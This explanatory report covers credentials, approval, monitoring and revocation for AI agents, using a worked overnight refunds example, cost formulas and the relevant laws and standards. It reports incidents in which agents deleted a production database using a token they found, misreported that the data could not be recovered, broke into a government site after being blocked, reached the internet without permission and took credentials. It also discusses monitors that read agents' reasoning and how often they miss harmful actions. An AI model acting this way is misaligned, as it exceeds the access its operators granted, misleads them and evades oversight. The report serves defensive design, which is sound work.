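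Crane wrote his account while the data still appeared to be lost. He had restored a three-month-old backup, and on the Saturday morning the rental firms couldn't find the bookings of customers who were arriving. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that Railway later recovered the database. Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on PocketOS's screen. PocketOS's customers lost a working day because nobody could tell them the data was recoverable.

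Requiring approval to release credentials would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent got the token from a file without asking anyone. It would have had to ask if Crane had kept the token in a credential broker. Requiring approval for every command might have worked, because Crane would have seen a request containing the word `volumeDelete`, although the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits, wouldn't have shown that it belonged to production. A bounded grant would have stopped the agent if it held a staging-only token and could find no other. Crane wants services to confirm destructive operations with a person through a channel the agent can't use. This is a form of risk-based approval, and it would probably have worked, since he had no reason to delete a volume.

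Railway mainly responded by making the damage reversible. Its dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, but its API, the interface that programs use, carried them out immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. The token in Crane's file would be as powerful as before, but PocketOS would have two days to notice and undo the deletion.

### Separate credentials for development and production

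Both deletions happened during development work. Developers give agents a lot of freedom in development because the worst result of a mistake there is usually having to rebuild a test database. If the same credential also opens production, the agent has the same freedom with live data. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when an API treats them alike, but an agent often doesn't. With separate credentials, an agent that confuses the two gets an error because production rejects the development credential.

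Li calls development and production separate trust domains and wants each to have its own agent identities and access policies. Even the same script should run under different identities when it deploys to a test system and when it deploys to production. Moving work from one domain to the other should require a person's explicit approval.

Li is stricter about an autonomous agent on a local machine, such as one that works overnight on a developer's laptop, and allows it no production credentials. Whatever the agent builds needs a person's approval and fresh authorisation before it touches production. Li's reasons are that the machine may be shared or outside the organisation's control, the agent can accumulate access to more systems during a long session, and one successful prompt injection can redirect it while its credentials are still valid. Li also forbids production credentials to ordinary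 coding assistants on a developer's machine, even if they request them.

PocketOS shows that refusing to give an agent production credentials is not enough if the agent can find some in the developer's files. The developer has to remove them from the machine, or at least from every folder the agent can read.

Replit's agent now works on a development database and can't modify the production one, according to Replit's documentation, though it can usually read production data through a read-only copy. The development workspace and the published app have separate connection strings, each containing its database's password. With this separation, the command that erased Lemkin's records would have reached only test data.

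The agent can still affect production in two ways. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's changes to the development database's structure into the production database. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protection again depends on how carefully a person reads. The agent could also reach another live database if a user stores its connection string among the app's secrets, because the restriction on the agent covers only the production database that Replit manages.

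Separation also has a drawback. An agent without production access can't repair a fault there, so someone else has to apply the fix. A read-only copy of production lets the agent diagnose the fault, but also lets it see customers' data.

The refunds agent needs production credentials because it pays real customers. The shop can still follow the reasoning behind Li's rule by running the agent on a server the shop controls instead of the finance manager's laptop. It can also give the test version of the agent a key that moves no real money, if the payments service offers one.

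### When a question is worth its cost

Once the shop has an estimate of the exposure, it can compare the benefit of asking a person with the cost. Asking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a run is harmful, d is the share of harmful runs that the approver catches, L is the loss from a harmful run and c is the cost of asking. The left side is the average loss that asking averts in each run.

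Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, or about one every 27 years for a nightly job. The finance manager answers one question a night, which costs $2 of her time, and catches half of the harmful runs.

| | Unlimited key | Cap of 20 refunds of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a harmful run (L) | $3,000,000 | $4,000 |
| Average loss per night without asking (p × L) | $300 | $0.40 |
| Average loss that asking averts (p × d × L) | $150 | $0.20 |
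| Cost of asking (c) | $2 | $2 |
| Break-even value of p | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The nightly question costs $2 and averts an expected loss of $150 with the unlimited key but only 20 cents with the cap, so it is worth asking only for the unlimited key. The break-even chance of a harmful run is c / (d × L), which is about one in 2,000 years of nightly runs for the unlimited key and about one in three years for the capped agent. If p stays at 1 in 10,000, a nightly question is worthwhile only when the exposure exceeds $40,000.

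The table also shows that the cap protects the shop better than the approver does. If the shop keeps the unlimited key and asks for approval every night, it loses an average of $150 a night, because the approver misses half of the harmful runs. If it adds the cap and never asks, it loses an average of 40 cents a night.

The shop doesn't know p. The Replit and PocketOS cases show that such losses happen, but nobody has counted the runs in which agents held similar credentials and did no harm. After n harmless runs, a standard approximation puts the upper 95% limit on p at 3/n, assuming that the risk stays constant and the runs are independent. The shop would therefore need about 3,000 harmless nightly runs, which would take more than eight years, to be reasonably sure that p is below the break-even of 1 in 1,000. For the unlimited key, no realistic record could show that p is below the break-even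 of 1 in 750,000, so the uncertainty hardly matters.

d depends on when and how often the shop asks for approval. If it asks at 02:00, before the agent has read any orders, the finance manager can't see an instruction hidden in one of them, so d would be close to zero for that kind of attack. If it asks once, just before payment, she can judge the whole batch of refunds. More questions would cost more and probably make her less attentive. Answering all 61 requests at $2 each would cost $122 a night, and with the unlimited key she would have to catch about 41% of harmful runs to justify that. Yan's participants did better than that and Anthropic's testers much worse, but both studies measured refusals of single requests, and she would have several chances to notice a run that makes several harmful requests.

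The formula treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $3,000,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $300, but the shop could survive losing $300 and might not survive losing $3,000,000. It could therefore reasonably pay more than $300 to avoid that risk. L may also be too high, because a harmful run might take much less than the maximum, which would reduce the benefit of asking.

Some losses have no obvious price. If customers' addresses leak through the agent's orders credential, the shop can estimate the cost of notifying them but not the harm to a customer who was hiding from a violent former partner. PocketOS got its database back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday checking calendars and emails to find out who had booked their cars.

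## What happens when nobody is there to approve

Asking the finance manager about a refund helps only if she answers, and the refunds agent works between 02:00 and 06:00, when she is asleep. What happens to an unanswered request depends on how the deployer has set up the software around the agent. There are four possibilities:

- The agent stalls until someone answers or the run ends.
- The request expires and the software refuses it.
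- The request passes to someone else, such as a colleague on call or a reviewing model.
- The agent goes ahead because a default setting allows the action.

An unattended agent does not automatically pause before risky actions, and UT Austin's lecture on agent systems lists the belief that it does as a common misunderstanding. The prompts in a coding agent come from its harness and cover only the tool calls that the harness carries out. If the shop's developer writes a scheduled program that calls the payments service directly, the program won't pause for approval, however large the refund, unless the developer builds in that step. The operating system can't provide this check because it can't distinguish a genuine refund from a false one.

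Ready-made products differ in what they do when nobody can approve a request. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, scheduled Codex runs keep the user's default sandbox settings. Under the restricted settings, a call that needs to go outside the sandbox fails, though the user can allow particular commands beforehand. By contrast, according to OpenClaw's *Codex approval and sandbox modes*, local sessions of OpenClaw, an agent program that can run Codex, have full access to the machine by default and never ask for approval, so that unattended work can continue when nobody is there to answer.

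OpenAI also offers a setting that sends Codex's approval requests to a reviewing model. If the model refuses, the agent must find a safer method or stop and ask the user, so it could still stall overnight. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code's scheduled cloud runs as having no approval prompts, but by August it said a run could sometimes stop and wait for the user. A deployer therefore needs to check the current behaviour, preferably by triggering a harmless request that requires approval and leaving it unanswered.

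### A pause with a time limit in AWS Step Functions

Step Functions is an AWS service that runs jobs made up of several steps. A developer can make one of those steps wait for a person:

1. The workflow reaches a refund that needs approval. It creates a task token, a random string that identifies the waiting step, and sends it to an approval application. The workflow then stops.
2. The application shows the refund to the finance manager. She uses the application's own login and never handles the AWS credentials.
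3. When she answers, the application returns the task token to Step Functions with a message of success or failure. The workflow then continues or follows its route for refusals.
4. If she doesn't answer within the time limit, the step fails with a timeout error. The workflow catches the error and sends the request to a second reviewer, or blocks the refund.

AWS recommends saving evidence, including the proposed action, the data behind it and the likely consequences, before notifying the reviewer. The reviewer can then see the information the agent had, even if she opens the request hours later.

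The developer has to add the time limit. Without one, the step can wait until the workflow reaches the service's one-year limit, according to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*. Its example sets a limit of 600 seconds, after which the step fails.

Waiting for requests to time out can also take hours. Suppose the finance manager has ten minutes to answer and a colleague then has ten more. If neither responds, each request takes 20 minutes to fail. If a workflow raised its 20 refunds one after another, they would take 400 minutes to fail, and a run that started at 02:00 would have got through only 12 by 06:00. If it raised all 20 together, they would all fail after 20 minutes.

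AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* includes a working example that emails the reviewer one link to approve and another to reject. It demonstrates the mechanism but would be a poor control for refunds. The email names the workflow run but doesn't describe the action. The links work without a login, and the workflow records the same email address as the approver no matter who clicks. A mail filter that opens links to check for malware could approve a request by accident. The whole run times out after an hour, without passing the request to a second reviewer.

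The agent's program also has to keep running during the wait. On AgentCore Runtime, an AWS service that hosts agents, a program that stops all other work while it waits for a reviewer may stop answering the service's health checks. The service ends the session after 15 minutes of unanswered checks, so AWS tells developers to run the wait in the background.

A default refusal is more useful if it gives a person something to act on. In UT Austin's lecture, a blocked agent reports why it stopped, what state it observed and what it proposes to do next, and it may not treat an operator's absence as permission. An emergency route around the approval is acceptable only with stronger proof of identity, a log and a later review.

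### CIBA sends the question to a phone

Step Functions holds back a step of the job, but a deployer can also hold back the credential. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way to do this, called CIBA. It extends OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.

The agent sends the authorization server a request that identifies the finance manager and the access it needs. The server replies at once with a request number and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example. It then contacts her phone, where she proves her identity and accepts or refuses. The agent gets the result in one of three ways:

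- In poll mode, the agent asks the server for the result at intervals, by default at least five seconds apart.
- In ping mode, the server tells the agent that a result is ready, and the agent collects it.
- In push mode, the server sends the token directly to the agent.

The agent receives no payments token until she agrees. If it has no other payments credential, it can't pay anything while it waits.

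South recommends CIBA for agents partly because an agent can do other work while it waits for approval. South adds that people can answer at their convenience, but they have to answer before the request expires. Two minutes is too short for someone who is asleep. The agent can ask for a longer expiry time, but the server doesn't have to grant it.

CIBA has separate error codes for a refusal and an expired request, so the shop could close a refund that the manager refused and put an expired request on a list for the morning. The agent should also keep its own timer. In ping or push mode, the server doesn't have to notify the agent that a request has expired, so an agent that relied on a message could wait forever.

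Some of CIBA's protections assume that the person is present and expects the request. Fernandez and colleagues give examples such as a customer paying at a shop terminal or speaking to a bank teller. A short "binding message" can appear on both the terminal and the phone so the customer can check that the two match. Someone who gets an agent's request at 03:00 has no second screen to compare with the phone. South suggests using the message to give the person rich context, but the specification recommends short, plain text. An order number and an amount might fit, but the customer's complaint probably wouldn't.

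CIBA also has an optional code, known only to the user, that stops strangers from sending requests to her phone. The program asking for approval must get the code from the user each time and must not store it, so an unattended agent can't use this protection. The shop would need another way to stop a faulty or compromised agent from sending her requests all night, such as a limit on the number of requests.

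### Azure SRE Agent's default for scheduled tasks

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for diagnosing and repairing faults in systems on its Azure cloud. In Review mode it proposes a repair, such as restarting a server, and waits for one of the agent's administrators to approve it. In Autonomous mode it makes the repair and reports it afterwards.

A new agent starts in Review mode, which could lead its owner to expect that it will always ask. But according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, as of October 26, 2026, scheduled tasks and plans for responding to incidents each have their own setting, and both default to Autonomous. The defaults changed during the year:

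| Setting | March 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Incident response plan | Review | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Agent's global mode | Review, as an upper limit | Review, as a fallback | Review, as a fallback |

In March, Microsoft described the global mode as a ceiling, so a task could use only Review until someone raised the global mode. By June, Microsoft had made it a fallback for tasks and plans with no mode of their own. An owner who knows only the March rules may not realize that tasks can now run without approval even when the global mode is Review.

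Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so an owner following this advice has to change the default for those incident plans. It recommends Autonomous for routine jobs such as daily health checks. For new uses, it suggests two to four weeks in Review, then switching to Autonomous for patterns the owner always approves, though an owner who approves by reflex will also see such patterns.

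Review mode pauses only operations on Azure infrastructure, while emails, chat messages and queries to outside data sources go ahead without approval. If the shop built its refunds agent on this service, Review mode would not stop refunds, because the payments service isn't part of Azure. The shop would have to add a separate rule for the payments tool.

Autonomous mode doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted run either. According to the June documentation, an autonomous agent that lacks a permission prompts the user for temporary access. A deployer who wants a task to finish overnight therefore has to grant the permissions it needs beforehand, as well as choose autonomous mode.

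### Approving a plan, a session or a vault beforehand

If nobody can answer during the run, a person can decide before it starts. In plan approval, the agent lists what it intends to do, and the person approves the list. According to UT Austin's lecture, the list must contain exact actions, because approving a goal such as "fix the refunds" leaves the agent to choose the customers and amounts later. The agent must also check just before acting that nothing relevant has changed. If something has, the agent stops and prepares a new plan.

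The refunds agent could read the orders at 17:00 and propose exact refunds, which the finance manager could approve before going home. At 02:00 the agent would check that each order was unchanged and that nobody had already paid the refund. Every refund would get a real review, but complaints that arrived after 17:00 would wait until the next day.

South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user first signs a general instruction with conditions, then signs for a specific purchase when the agent finds something to buy. For tasks authorised in advance, the agent can create the second approval itself if the purchase meets the conditions precisely. The agent can then buy while the user sleeps, but the user no longer judges the particular purchase.

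Session approval requires less preparation, but nobody reviews individual actions. The session's time limit also has to match the hours of the run. If the finance manager approved a session at 18:00 with 1Password for Claude's nine-hour maximum, it would lapse at 03:00, an hour into the night's work. A session from 02:00 to 06:00 would cover the whole run without leaving the credentials available all evening. South also suggests limiting how many times a credential works. A payments token that worked only 20 times would stop a runaway agent even if nobody was awake to revoke the token.

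1Password recommends a dedicated vault, which the program opens with the token of a service account, an account for a program instead of a person. The program fetches each secret when it needs it, and the deployer can replace a secret in the vault without changing the program. This suits unattended work because no step depends on a person. However, the deployer can't refuse a particular use, and the program receives the secret itself, so a fault could expose it. The token also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can read everything in the vault.

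### The refunds agent's waiting time

Under per-access approval, with the agent waiting for each answer before it makes its next request, the total wait is the number of requests multiplied by the average time to answer:

61 × 3 minutes = 183 minutes

The window from 02:00 to 06:00 is 240 minutes, which leaves 57 minutes for the agent's own work. Even this requires someone to be awake all night, and Rojas doubted that agencies could afford that kind of staffing. If the average answer took four minutes instead of three, the waits alone would total 244 minutes and the job would miss its deadline. It would also miss the deadline if a single request went unanswered for an hour.

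Most of the three minutes is the time it takes the approver to notice the request and get to it. Even with the richest approval screen, deciding would take only about 34 of the 183 minutes. The shop could cut the wait to 60 minutes by asking only about refunds, or shorten it by presenting all the refunds in one list after the agent had finished its reads, but somebody would still have to be awake to approve them.

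One approval at 18:00 removes the wait. But if the agent doesn't read the orders until 02:00, the finance manager approves before anyone knows which refunds it will propose. She can cap the agent at 20 refunds of up to $200 each, but she can't catch a customer who has claimed twice for the same parcel. Her approval has the same effect as a bounded grant that she renews each day.

A compromise is to let the agent pay routine refunds overnight and hold unusual ones until morning. Suppose it holds any refund that exceeds $150 or goes to a card other than the one used for the order. On a typical night, 17 of the 20 refunds are routine, and the agent pays them without waiting. It saves the other three with the order details and the reason for holding each one, then finishes its run before 06:00.

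The finance manager finds three requests when she starts work at 08:30. She spends three minutes on each and can ask colleagues for help. The agent's overnight permission to make payments has ended by then, so each approval has to authorise a new token for that one refund. Before paying, the agent checks that the order is unchanged and that daytime staff haven't already refunded it. Any request she hasn't answered by noon expires and goes to customer service as an unpaid claim.

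The delay is probably worthwhile for these refunds. If 5% of held refunds are false and she catches 60% of those, holding a $180 refund saves $5.40 on average. A customer who is asleep loses little by waiting until 08:30. But the 17 routine refunds still go out without her review, so a false $84 refund to the original card would be paid.

Holding works less well when the delay itself causes damage. If the shop's website fails at 03:00 and the shop loses $500 in sales an hour, an agent that waits until 08:00 for permission to restart a server costs it $2,500. For that job, the shop would do better to pay someone to be on call or to give the agent a grant that only lets it restart that server.

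## Whether anyone can see the access in time to stop it

While the refunds agent runs overnight, nobody is awake to approve its accesses, but the shop could still watch the agent and cut it off when something goes wrong. People use the word "visibility" for three separate parts of this:

- A record exists. The payments service logs every refund, so someone can look them up later.
- Someone or something reads the record at once. At 02:05 a program notices that refunds are going out much faster than usual.
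- Whoever or whatever reads it can stop the agent. The program, or the person it wakes, can cut off the payments credential.

Only all three together can replace approval beforehand. A log that nobody opens until 08:30 may help the shop recover its money, but it doesn't prevent the loss. An alert can't stop the access if the person it wakes can't disable the credential. Even with all three, the first harmful access has usually happened before anyone reacts, so the shop has to be able to bear whatever the agent does in the meantime.

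### What a useful record contains

Suppose the agent refunds $84 on an order. The table compares a useful record of that refund with the log the shop would have if the agent shared a service account with a daytime support tool and a bookkeeping script.

| Detail | Useful record | Log of the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refunds agent | `svc-finance` |
| Task | Nightly run that began at 02:00 | Missing |
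| Person behind it | Finance manager, who approved the limits | Missing |
| Operation | Create a refund | Create a refund |
| Resource | Order 18442 | Order 18442 |
| Decision | Permitted under the current refund limits | Missing |
| Result | $84 paid at 02:14 | $84 paid at 02:14 |

With the shared account, the shop can't tell from the log which of the three programs paid the customer. Li considers such logging a complete failure for agents that act for a named person, and wants the system to record the chain of delegation when the action happens rather than reconstruct it later. The shared account also makes the agent harder to stop, because disabling `svc-finance` would stop the support tool and the bookkeeping script too, which gives the person on call a reason to hesitate.

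Cloudflare's Agent Access Model includes an activity log with all seven details. The components that issue credentials, check requests and control network connections write the entries and cannot edit them afterwards. Each entry also shows which component enforced the decision and which version of the agent's shrinking permissions applied at the time, so an investigator can see why the system allowed a request at 02:10 and refused the same request at 02:20. Entries distinguish reading from creating, changing and deleting, because the shop has a different problem if an agent has read 10,000 orders than if it has altered them.

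The agent doesn't write the authoritative entries, though Silverlock allows a model's own reports as a supplement. Silverlock points out that an attacker who can influence a model's actions through the text it reads can influence its account of those actions in the same way. The account can also be wrong without an attacker, as when Replit's agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore his database.

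The log has gaps, which Silverlock says deployers should state openly. It covers only activity that passes through the enforcing components. The network component may record that the agent connected to an outside server but be unable to read what the agent sent, and a fault in the logging system can lose entries. If an agent finds a forgotten token, as PocketOS's did, and uses it over a connection that bypasses the gateway, the log will look as if the access never happened. Someone could also tamper with the log unless the storage system prevents it.

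A fuller record isn't always better, because it may contain customers' personal details. Silverlock advises against storing every prompt and response and leaves each organisation to decide how long to keep entries, subject to any legal duties.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, adds that a log of permissions is not enough, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do things nobody intended. In its example, a company lets an agent draft replies to support tickets. To improve its answers, the agent retrieves customers' purchase histories, compares them with billing records and searches complaint logs. Its credentials allow all of this, but nobody agreed to it. ISACA therefore wants logs to cover the tools the agent called, the kinds of data it accessed, everything it changed and any errors.

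Fewer than 25% of organisations had documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities, according to a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals cited by ISACA. The security company Oasis Security commissioned the survey. The question was about policies, so the result doesn't show how many organisations could trace which data an agent had read.

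ISACA suggests testing traceability by choosing one completed piece of work and trying to follow it back through every step to the original human request. The shop could pick a refund from last month and see whether anyone can trace the payment to the nightly run, and from there to the finance manager's approval of the limits.

### Ending access during a run

Suppose the authorization server gives the refunds agent a one-hour payments token at 02:00. At 02:05 the shop sees false refunds and withdraws the agent's permission. If the payments service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it doesn't detect the withdrawal and accepts the token until 03:00.

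Li's remedy is the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a specification for telling connected systems about changes that affect a session. In the refunds case, it would work as follows:

1. The shop's monitoring program detects the false refunds, and the shop revokes the agent's session at the authorization server.
2. The server sends a notice to every connected service that has subscribed to such events.
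3. The payments service finds the agent's active session and ends it, without waiting for the token to expire.
4. If the agent has started other agents to help with its work, their sessions end too.

Li says deployers have to plan for the last step when they design the system. Otherwise, an agent that passed work to three others could lose its own access while the others kept working.

CAEP works only with services that subscribe to the notices and act on them. The shop doesn't run the payments service, so it can't make it do either. But the shop controls its own gateway, which can refuse the agent's next request even while the token is still valid, as long as the agent can't reach the payments service another way.

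An open connection can also outlast the permission that allowed it. If the agent logs in to the orders database once and keeps the connection open, the database may not check the credential again. To prevent this, Silverlock's design has the network close or recheck existing connections whenever the agent's permissions shrink.

For an agent on a developer's machine, Li also wants the credential broker to watch the running program and stop issuing tokens if the program's signature changes. This could catch malware that replaces the agent, but it seems less likely to catch prompt injection, which changes the text the model reads and can leave the program unchanged.

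### What a delay costs

Suppose the refunds agent has no cap and an injected instruction makes it pay one false refund of $60 every second. The loss is

L = v × min(D, T)

where v is the amount paid per second, D is the delay in seconds between the first false refund and an effective stop, and T is the number of seconds the token still has to run. The formula uses the smaller of D and T because the refunds end when someone stops them or when the token expires, whichever comes first.

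A delay of 15 minutes costs 900 seconds × $60, or $54,000. The alert might take five minutes to go off, the person on call eight minutes to wake up and understand it, and the revocation two minutes to take effect. Shortening any of these would save the shop money. For example, halving the time before the alert would save $9,000.

With a one-hour token that nobody can revoke, the loss is $216,000 if the refunds begin as soon as the agent receives the token. A faster alert wouldn't reduce the loss, because someone who noticed after ten seconds still couldn't stop the other 3,590 refunds. This figure assumes that the agent can't renew its token. If the server renews it automatically every hour, the loss keeps growing until someone turns off renewal.

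The shop would have to stop these refunds in about 66 seconds to keep the loss within the $4,000 that the agent's usual cap allows. Someone woken by the alert could hardly do that. With the cap in place, the agent would use up its 20 refunds in 20 seconds, so an alert would mainly prompt the shop to start recovering the money.

Silverlock describes how an agent with database and internet access can read a table and send it to an outsider before a monitor designed for human speed finishes taking its sample. To stop the transfer, an automatic control has to check the request before it goes out.

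### How long real incidents went unnoticed

On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

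| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team notices the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |

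OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of past test and training runs. It therefore had a record of what its agent had done, but its staff apparently didn't recognise the breach for weeks. OpenAI then took about another month to notify Services Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The email went to an address where the public can report security problems, and it sat there for almost 36 hours. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, but staff checked that inbox only once a day.

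The harm was small. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It also said that a review had found no evidence of access to patient records. If the agent had been copying patient records, the same delays would have given it nearly three months to do so.

The agent used no account or password. It made the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, so a log of credential use would not have recorded the breach, and nobody would have received a request to release a login. Refused requests might have given an earlier warning. The agent had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the Medicare site had also blocked the agent before it found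 a way around. A monitor could raise an alert when an agent keeps trying new routes after refusals.

Stolen credentials did play a part in another OpenAI incident. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on July 10, and the intrusion began the next day. By July 12, the agents had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. On July 19, monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff traced the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

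OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the message board. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later.

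The June alert reached people quickly, and they had the power to act, but they misjudged what they saw. In early July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. It removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. A deployer therefore needs to decide beforehand which signs require a stop, and ensure that whoever gets the alert also gets earlier warnings.

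These two cases can't show how long such incidents usually go unnoticed. Both came from one company's internal tests, which had fewer safeguards than its public products. They became public because they were serious, and a deployer that stops an agent within a minute rarely has a reason to announce it.

### Whether automatic monitoring can replace a person

A program can react faster than any person. The shop's gateway could suspend the payments credential if the agent tried to make more than five refunds in a minute. At one refund a second, the sixth request would fail and the loss would be $300. But an attacker who kept to five refunds a minute could still take $72,000 between 02:00 and 06:00, so the shop would also need a limit on the night's total, as it did with the $150 approval threshold.

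For harm that is harder to define, a deployer can use a language model to monitor the agent. IT Brief Australia describes a monitor that OpenAI uses on its internal coding agents. The monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks the agent's tool calls and written reasoning for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. It reviews each session within 30 minutes of the session ending. On the refunds agent, such a monitor would report by 06:30, which is useful for an investigation but too late to stop anything that happened overnight.

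OpenAI later adopted a monitor that can interrupt a session. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that the company paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that if the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. Human approval therefore returns only after the monitor has found something suspicious.

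OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before, and reported that the safeguards caught far more of the unwanted actions. That is encouraging, but the designers already knew about those failures, so the test can't show how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, though this is its own judgement in hindsight. It had such monitors in July and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the breach. It now requires them for training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June nobody stopped the test.

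For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is better than letting the activity continue until someone proves it is dangerous. But in the refunds example, a 30-minute delay would cost $108,000, even if the alert came with the first refund. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

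A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning has some of the weakness Silverlock sees in an agent's account of itself, because the model produces that text too. Giving the monitor the gateway's records as well is safer. The refunds agent's reasoning might describe a payment as routine, while the gateway's record shows the money went to a card that didn't pay for the order.

The evidence for relying on a person to watch the agent is also weak. Participants in Li, Dai and colleagues' experiment rarely noticed that their agent was compromised, and OpenAI's on-call staff misread a genuine alert. If an uncapped credential could be used to do serious damage in minutes, an automatic stop is more realistic than having someone watch overnight. Whether it can replace prior approval depends on how much harm the agent can do before the stop and how often the monitor misses harmful actions. For example,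 Claude Code's model reviewer missed about one in six real unauthorised actions in Anthropic's test.

False alarms limit how cautious an automatic stop can be. If every false alarm paused the whole run, a monitor as accurate as that reviewer would delay harmless refunds about one night in five, which the shop could probably tolerate. A monitor like the reviewer's more cautious first stage would delay them almost every night, and the finance manager would again have to approve refunds in the morning.

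## What laws and standards require

Some deployers have a person approve every access because they believe that compliance demands it. The main laws and standards that apply to an agent's credentials rarely do. They make three different demands, which are easy to confuse because people call all of them "human in the loop":

- **A person must be answerable.** After a wrong refund, the shop can name whoever gave the agent its authority.
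- **A person must be able to intervene.** While the agent runs, someone can stop it.
- **A person must agree beforehand.** No refund goes out until someone has said yes to it.

Under the refunds agent's bounded grant, no one approves individual refunds. The agent still meets the requirement for an accountable person if the audit trail links each refund to the finance manager who set the limits. Someone can intervene only if a colleague on call can cut off the payments credential between 02:00 and 06:00.

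Per-access approval ensures that a person agrees to each access, but it doesn't guarantee that they can stop the session later or that anyone is accountable for it. Someone who approves a login at 02:00 may have no way to end the session at 02:10, and the log may record "approved" without the approver's name.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds companies that supply AI systems in the European Union (providers) and organisations that use them in their work (deployers). Its detailed rules on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its purpose, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. The Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed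 purposes and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

Many agents with powerful credentials fall outside these rules, because holding a credential doesn't make an agent high-risk. Refunding purchases, for example, is not on the list of high-risk uses. An agent that ranks staff for promotion is probably high-risk, but one that uses the same personnel database login to add up unused holiday probably isn't.

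Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. These duties apply whether or not anyone approved the logged events.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A person can do all of this without approving each action in advance.

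The same article does require prior confirmation for software that identifies people remotely by biometrics, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for some police and border work. The legislators limited this requirement to a narrow class of systems, which is a good reason not to read it into the general rule. This is an argument from the wording, however, and a regulator could still expect approval for a particular high-risk use.

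The provider's instructions can also make approval compulsory. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the provider of a recruitment agent specifies that a person must confirm every rejection, a deployer that turns off the confirmation breaches the Act.

Without such an instruction, a high-risk agent could comply under risk-based approval or a bounded grant, provided that trained staff watch it and can stop it. The deployer would struggle to show effective oversight during an unattended run, for example if the recruitment agent rejected applicants at 03:00 with nobody on call. An automatic stop would help, but Article 14 gives people the power to stop the agent. Holding the rejections until morning would avoid the problem. Per-access approval doesn't guarantee compliance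 either, since an approver who has stopped reading the requests isn't overseeing the agent effectively.

### PCI DSS

PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, is more relevant to the refunds agent. It covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect the security of that data. It isn't a law, but banks and card companies impose it by contract, so it binds most shops that take cards.

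If the agent sends only an order number and an amount, and the payments service alone holds the card numbers, most of the standard's requirements fall on the payments service. Suppose instead that the agent's account can reach stored card data. Version 4.0.1 of the standard, published in 2024, then requires the shop to do the following:

- give the account the least privilege it needs to work, and limit it to the systems that need it
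- have an authorised person approve those privileges
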